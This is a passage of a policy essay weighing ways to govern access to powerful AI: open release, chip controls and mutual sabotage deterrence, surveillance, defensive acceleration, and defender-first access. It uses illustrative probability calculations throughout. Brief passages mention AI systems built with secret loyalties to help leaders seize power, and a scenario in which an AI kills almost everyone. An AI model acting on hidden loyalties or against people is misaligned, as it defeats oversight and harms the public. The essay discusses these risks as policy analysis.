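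A GNET article argues that it is no longer safe to assume that would-be attackers will always lack the capability to carry out their intentions. It suggests that much of the dangerous information is already online, and that AI makes it easier to act on. The article draws on tests by Alice, an AI safety company with a commercial interest in the subject, and does not call a catastrophe inevitable. The claim seems right as a warning against relying on one obstacle forever, but the tests involved asking models for guidance, which is the part of an attacker's capability that AI supplies most easily.

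A delay is useful if defenders need less time than attackers. Suppose that defenders get a new capability immediately, extremists get a usable copy six months later, and repairs take two years. That leaves a dangerous period of eighteen months. If a lack of skills and materials holds the extremists back for another three years, the defenders finish first. If AI reduces those three years to one, the dangerous period returns and lasts six months. The claim that extremists won't get the capability before defences are ready is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that they never will, but defending it requires estimating how long both sides will take.

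### Who has to prove what?

Anyone who says that extremists will never get superhuman AI has to rule out every way of getting it. A group might open an account, download a published model, use a stolen one, or benefit when another developer catches up. Suppose each of these four routes independently has a 90 percent chance of staying closed for the next decade. The chance that all four stay closed is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. With 99 percent for each, it is about 96 percent, but someone would have to show that the four figures were realistic, and they would still cover only ten years.

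Anyone who claims that a balance would keep the peace has to show that defences would work in time against groups that don't fear punishment, in biology as well as in hacking. The facts that most people are peaceful and that governments have more computers help the argument but aren't enough.

People who predict disaster also need to show that a willing group could overcome the obstacles that remain after it downloads a model. Those obstacles differ for cyberattacks, chemical attacks and deliberate pandemics, so evidence about one doesn't settle the matter for the others.

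Nobody can recall a model after its release, which is a good reason to examine releases more carefully and to demand evidence beforehand from those who want to release one. But waiting can also do permanent harm, for instance if it delays a cure, so the fact that a release can't be undone doesn't prove that every release is a mistake.

The claims that extremists won't get the capability and that the balance would hold if they did can support each other. If there is a 34 percent chance that extremists get the capability within a decade, and a 30 percent chance that the balance fails if they do, the combined risk is about 10 percent. But giving everyone access raises the first probability. If it rises to nearly 100 percent, the combined risk rises to nearly 30 percent. Someone who supports broad access therefore can't answer doubts about the balance by saying that extremists won't have the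 AI.

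## Would restricting access be any more stable?

Broad access could be dangerous and still be the best policy available. Zuckerberg's fallback argument is that concentrating AI in a few hands would be worse. We should therefore apply the same three tests to the alternatives: whether anyone gains by departing from the arrangement, whether small shocks die out, and whether the world survives a single error.

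In the three-player game, A and B could stop C only by keeping the button away from C or making the button fail. Restricting access has the clear advantage of attempting the first. But somebody has to guard the button, and the guard may be a rival state, a world authority or a company with plans of its own.

### Keeping AI from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states limit what terrorist groups and small pariah states are able to do, whatever they intend. It argues that great powers can deter one another, but that these groups and states are too unpredictable to deter.

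The first part of the plan is compute security, which means treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Only a few companies can make the chips, and inspectors can count them. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and officials would check that the chips stayed where the buyer said they were. A chip could also detect its approximate location and shut down in the wrong country. The second part is information security, which keeps thieves from copying the models. The third is AI security, in which companies detect and refuse malicious requests, as firms that make synthetic DNA screen their orders for known pathogens.

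Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread widely if it helps defence more than attack, and hold it back if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. Zuckerberg could accept that rule, but they disagree with him about the facts. They think attackers have a strong advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure. Unlike a web browser, which gets frequent fixes, the software in a power station may go years without one because the station can't stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business.

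Zuckerberg accepts some restriction too. In his essay for Meta, he writes that export controls on chips have slowed foreign AI companies and should continue. But he opposes restricting foreign open models, which an extremist group can download as easily as anyone else.

Chip controls would work best against a group that needs a lot of computing, because running a team of a million AI agents requires a data centre that inspectors can find. A group that only wants expert advice may need just one downloaded model and a good computer. Its main obstacle would be the secrecy of the model, which a single leak would permanently end. Restriction therefore fails the third test if a leaked model is enough to cause a catastrophe, but passes if the group would still lack materials or skills.

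### Sabotage as a balance of power

If only states had the strongest AI, one of them might try to get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that its rivals would not wait for this to happen, because a superintelligence would threaten their survival whether or not the leading state kept control of it. They could spy on the project, sabotage it secretly, launch open cyberattacks on it, or in the worst case bomb its data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

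Suppose that a state values dominance at 100, loses 20 by attempting it whether or not it succeeds, and expects rivals to stop the attempt with probability *s*. The attempt is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 20, so the state holds back if *s* is above 0.8. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use this logic, called deterrence by denial, to answer Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's objection that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and attribution of nuclear deterrence. Rivals sabotage the attempt before the state has the weapon, so nobody has to retaliate, and the risk of sabotage can deter the state even if it would never learn who was responsible.

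Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues raised an objection that is harder to answer. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may not persuade it to give up. In the example, if an attempt costs only 5, the state holds back only when *s* is above 0.95. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals can increase the pressure in steps, and that a state which carries on has to spend heavily on protecting its project. This would slow the state down, but that achieves less than a standoff in which nobody tries.

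Critics also doubt that states would know when to act. David Abecassis thinks that once AI systems can do AI research without people, the leader might pull ahead within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

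MAIM looks weakest on the second test. Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence will lead states to attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold worries about sudden advances that catch rivals off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They propose inspections, talks about where the limits lie, and an agreed order of escalation, which should help calm a false alarm. Still, once governments regard sabotage as a normal response, a nervous leader may find it easier to order it on a rumour. The world could survive a mistake that spoils a training run and costs money, but a mistaken missile strike on another nuclear power could start a war.

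In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney has since tried to put numbers on the argument, using an example in which the United States leads and China considers sabotage. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built artificial superintelligence (ASI). If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These estimates are one person's judgements, and he treats whether the standoff would last for years as a further question.

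The two halves of the plan also conflict. Sabotage requires that rivals can break into each other's AI projects, and Delaney's list of policies for supporters of MAIM includes stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. But keeping a model away from terrorists requires a laboratory that thieves can't break into. A laboratory could perhaps be secure against a small group and still open to a great power's spies, as long as the spies were far better hackers. Their advantage would narrow if the group already had a superhuman AI hacker from somewhere else. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that MAIM works only if destabilising AI stays with rational actors, so a leak to extremists could also undo the balance between states.

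They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. Its purpose is to give states time and a reason to agree on inspections, which would let them develop stronger AI together without fearing a secret race.

### Policing everyone

Bostrom, who used the glass bomb to illustrate cheap mass destruction, considers more drastic remedies. People could hold back dangerous technology or try to reduce the number of people who want to use it. He doubts that either would be enough. That leaves preventive policing good enough to stop almost any small group before it acts, and global governance strong enough to make every country cooperate. Policing against extremists would need global governance to work, because if 190 countries watched their laboratories closely and five refused, a patient group would move to one of the five.

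In Bostrom's extreme version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads encrypted video and sound for machines to interpret. He describes it to show what might be necessary in a very dangerous world, but warns that such a system could serve a tyrant. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, quotes the scenario in *d/acc* (2025) as an example of extreme central control. He objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He writes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spread through the air. When many countries rely on one authority, they are likely to share its mistakes.

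Total surveillance might pass the first test against small groups, because an attack would seldom get far enough to be worth trying. It might not pass against the people running the system. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, considers who could use advanced AI to seize power. It argues that the most likely to do so are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that this could happen even in established democracies.

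The report identifies three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. Someone could build secret loyalties into an AI that others trust with important work. A few people could have sole access to superhuman planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. Restricting AI to a small circle creates the last danger directly and may make the other two harder for outsiders to notice.

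Davidson and colleagues recommend measures that don't require giving the AI to everybody. They want rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and the strongest systems to be shared among several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

Sharing AI among more institutions can make a coup harder, but it also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for example, that each institution with the AI has a 10 percent chance over a decade of coming under the control of people who want to seize power, and that they succeed only if they control every institution that has it. Suppose also that each institution has a 2 percent chance of letting a copy reach extremists, and that these chances are independent.

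| Institutions with the AI | Chance of a coup | Chance of a leak | Chance of at least one of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 2% | about 12% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% | about 5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6% | about 6% |
| 10 | almost zero | 18% | about 18% |
| 100 | almost zero | 87% | about 87% |

With these invented numbers, two or three institutions are safer than one and much safer than a hundred. But this holds only if the others can stop an institution that tries to seize power. If any one of them could seize power alone, the chance of a coup with ten institutions would be 65 percent instead of almost zero. An institution might be able to do that if it found the kind of hundredfold improvement that worries Zuckerberg. The table also counts a coup and a leak as equally bad, although extremists with a leaked model might still fail.

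### Is concentration the lesser evil?

The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* defends concentrating power while acknowledging the danger. An attacker can prepare several attacks at once, and defenders need an answer to each. Even if defenders learn to stop pandemics, a superhuman AI may invent other cheap weapons that nobody can stop. The author concludes that people can safely share the strongest AI only after a central authority has got it first and used its lead to take dangerous capabilities away from everyone else. In the author's view, a few generous people among the rulers would then be enough to give the rest of humanity comfortable lives.

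One commenter came to almost the opposite conclusion, that cheap weapons that favour attack are good for freedom, as long as a handful of people can harm the strongest powers without being able to defeat them. The commenter argued that many people enjoy power over others more than helping them, so a world that depended on a few rulers' kindness would contain a lot of abuse and a little charity. The commenter thinks ordinary people gained political rights because firearms let a peasant kill a knight. In North Korea, by contrast, the government has nuclear weapons and its citizens have nothing comparable to use against it.

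The historical evidence is weaker than the commenter suggests. China had gunpowder by the ninth century, but emperors ruled it for another thousand years. Still, the commenter is probably right not to count on the rulers' generosity, because new rulers can take away what earlier ones gave.

They disagree mainly about how much harm a small group could do. The commenter can't imagine a weapon that would let a terrorist cell defeat an army, but a group that wants mass death doesn't have to defeat one. Some people would accept the risk of cheap weapons that could kill thousands in order to keep rulers afraid of their subjects. If the weapons could kill billions, though, being able to frighten a tyrant would be little comfort, because the person with the weapon might be C.

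### Defence without a monopoly

Buterin's proposal, d/acc, is meant to reduce both dangers. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others, in this case those that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin argues that spreading AI without improving defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody seizing permanent power as everyone's protector. He also thinks slowing all technology can't work forever, since whoever cheats will get ahead.

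Buterin's most detailed example is airborne disease. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests that immediately tell people they are infected by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. If each person would otherwise have infected 15 others, they would infect only 0.8 on average, and the disease would die out. Without working tests, the factor would be 6, each person would infect 2.5 others, and the outbreak would grow. An engineered disease that spread twice as easily would also keep spreading even with all three measures, because each person would infect 1.7 others. The measures would have to work together in most buildings, in many countries, before an attack.

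Buterin was writing about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which an AI kills almost everyone. Air filters would work equally well against a disease released by extremists, who would usually have fewer resources than the AI in the scenario. But his argument about deterrence applies less well to extremists. He says a good chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. A group with nothing to lose might try anyway, so the filters would have to stop the disease.

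Buterin also wants more central control than the word "decentralized" suggests. *d/acc* discusses making people legally liable for harm, including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give a water company a strong reason to repair its systems. If liability were not enough, he would support having the means to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Chips in large data centres might run only if three international bodies signed an authorisation each week. He exempts consumer computers to avoid spying on everyone, so a group running a small model on its own machine could carry on through the pause.

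Buterin wrote that defence should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) called this perhaps the only item in Buterin's list of policy implications that he disagreed with. He too would rather armour the sheep when there is a choice, but he argues that sometimes there isn't, so he wants to decide case by case. His example is murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because they can't give everybody body armour.

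The murder example is a good reason to keep the police, but it also shows their limits. Catching murderers works tolerably well because each one usually kills few people before being caught. The police have to find a group planning one enormous attack before it acts, which requires much more surveillance. Armour works even if nobody knows who the attacker is. Police and armour can also support each other, since an attacker would have to get past both.

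Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that blanket hostility to open-source AI is risky, and that building one dominant AI is not the only way forward. He wants countries to govern the most advanced AI together, and thinks this could work even if attack generally beats defence. He compares such a body to the UN Security Council, which is much less dangerous than a single ruler. Another commenter, Noah Weinberger, replied that the Council's five permanent members can each veto whatever they see as a threat. All five may never agree, although the United States and China could make an agreement by themselves.

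In the same discussion Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he had not read Buterin's essay, doubted that people build defences in time. If defensive AI always stayed ahead, he asked, where was the AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI? Governments did not make massive investments in defence even after Covid. Failure to build defences in time is the most serious problem for d/acc, which passes the third test only for attacks that people have prepared for. It fails if the filters have not been installed when an attack comes, even if nobody seizes power or starts a war.

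### Letting defenders go first

Defender-first access is meant to address this delay, and AI companies applied it to their models' hacking abilities in 2026. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI gave only selected users the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

The head start from restricting access lasts until someone else offers the same capability with fewer limits or a thief copies it, and nobody can know in advance how long that will take. About a month after the AI Security Institute reported Mythos Preview's first score on a simulated attack, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched that score. Companies still controlled access to such abilities at the time, so the match did not make them available to everyone, but Anthropic could no longer keep them scarce just by restricting its own model.

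Suppose 1,000 hospitals get a four-month head start and 700 of them repair their systems. When it ends, 300 are still open to attack, and a group willing to attack any hospital will probably find one of them. The head start still protected the other 700, and it may have given the software's makers enough time to fix the worst flaws for everyone. This policy works best against hacking, since four months would be far too short to replace old control equipment or fit air filters across a country.

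Who gets access first also matters. Large banks and software companies can use early access well, while a rural clinic may not have anyone to operate the AI. During the head start, only the first users have an AI that is superhuman at hacking, which is one of the dangers in the report on coups. They could use it to break into systems as well as to repair them, though a few months of exclusive access is less alarming than a permanent monopoly.

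Zuckerberg's proposal to share training checkpoints, or unfinished models, with the government would let it start looking for flaws earlier without delaying the public release. A checkpoint from three months before release would give the government a head start of about three months. But an unfinished model may miss flaws that the final one can find. If the checkpoint finds 90 of a system's 100 flaws and the final model finds those and nine more, the government can repair 90 by release day, and an attacker with the final model can use the other nine. The government would have to keep searching with each new version, and some repairs would still come after the release.

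Zuckerberg is more flexible about delay than some of his language suggests. He says that holding back an American model by even a month could give foreign companies the lead, but also that taking longer to reduce new risks may be safer when American companies are further ahead. He therefore prefers close cooperation to a fixed review period. He also objects strongly to long delays, because he thinks the most dangerous course would be for companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound.

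He also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation helps open models catch up, as he wants, and it would also shorten any head start that depends on rivals being unable to copy the leader.

### When an arrangement fails

The options fail in different ways, and some failures are much harder to reverse than others.

| Option | What it needs to work | How it fails | Can people undo the failure? |
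| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad access | Defences that are ready before extremists can carry out a catastrophic attack, in biology as well as hacking | A group finds a gap that defenders have not closed | They can't recall the models, but may recover from a limited attack |
| Restriction by states, with threats of sabotage | Tight control of chips and models, and rivals who can check on each other | A model leaks, or a false alarm leads to war | They can repeat a spoiled training run, but can't recall a leaked model or undo a nuclear war |
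| Central control | Policing in every country, and rulers who don't abuse it | The rulers become tyrants, or make a mistake that affects everyone | Perhaps not, if AI lets the rulers do without human helpers |
| Defensive acceleration | Money and time to install protection almost everywhere | The protection comes too late or doesn't cover the attack | They can improve it after a limited attack, but not after a fatal one |
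| Defender-first access | A head start longer than the repairs take, and help for weaker defenders | A rival or thief ends the head start early | They can continue the repairs, but can't restore the head start |

Unlike a release, a temporary restriction can be reversed. Suppose that releasing a model would bring benefits worth 10 a year but has a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and that a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous. Releasing it immediately has an expected loss of 50, while waiting forgoes benefits worth 10, so waiting is better. If the chance of that loss is 0.5 percent, the expected loss is only 5, and releasing the model immediately is better.

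This calculation assumes that a year of testing gives a clear answer, and that whoever has the model then gives up sole control. A company or government that is used to being the only one with superhuman AI could decide that it needs another year of testing.
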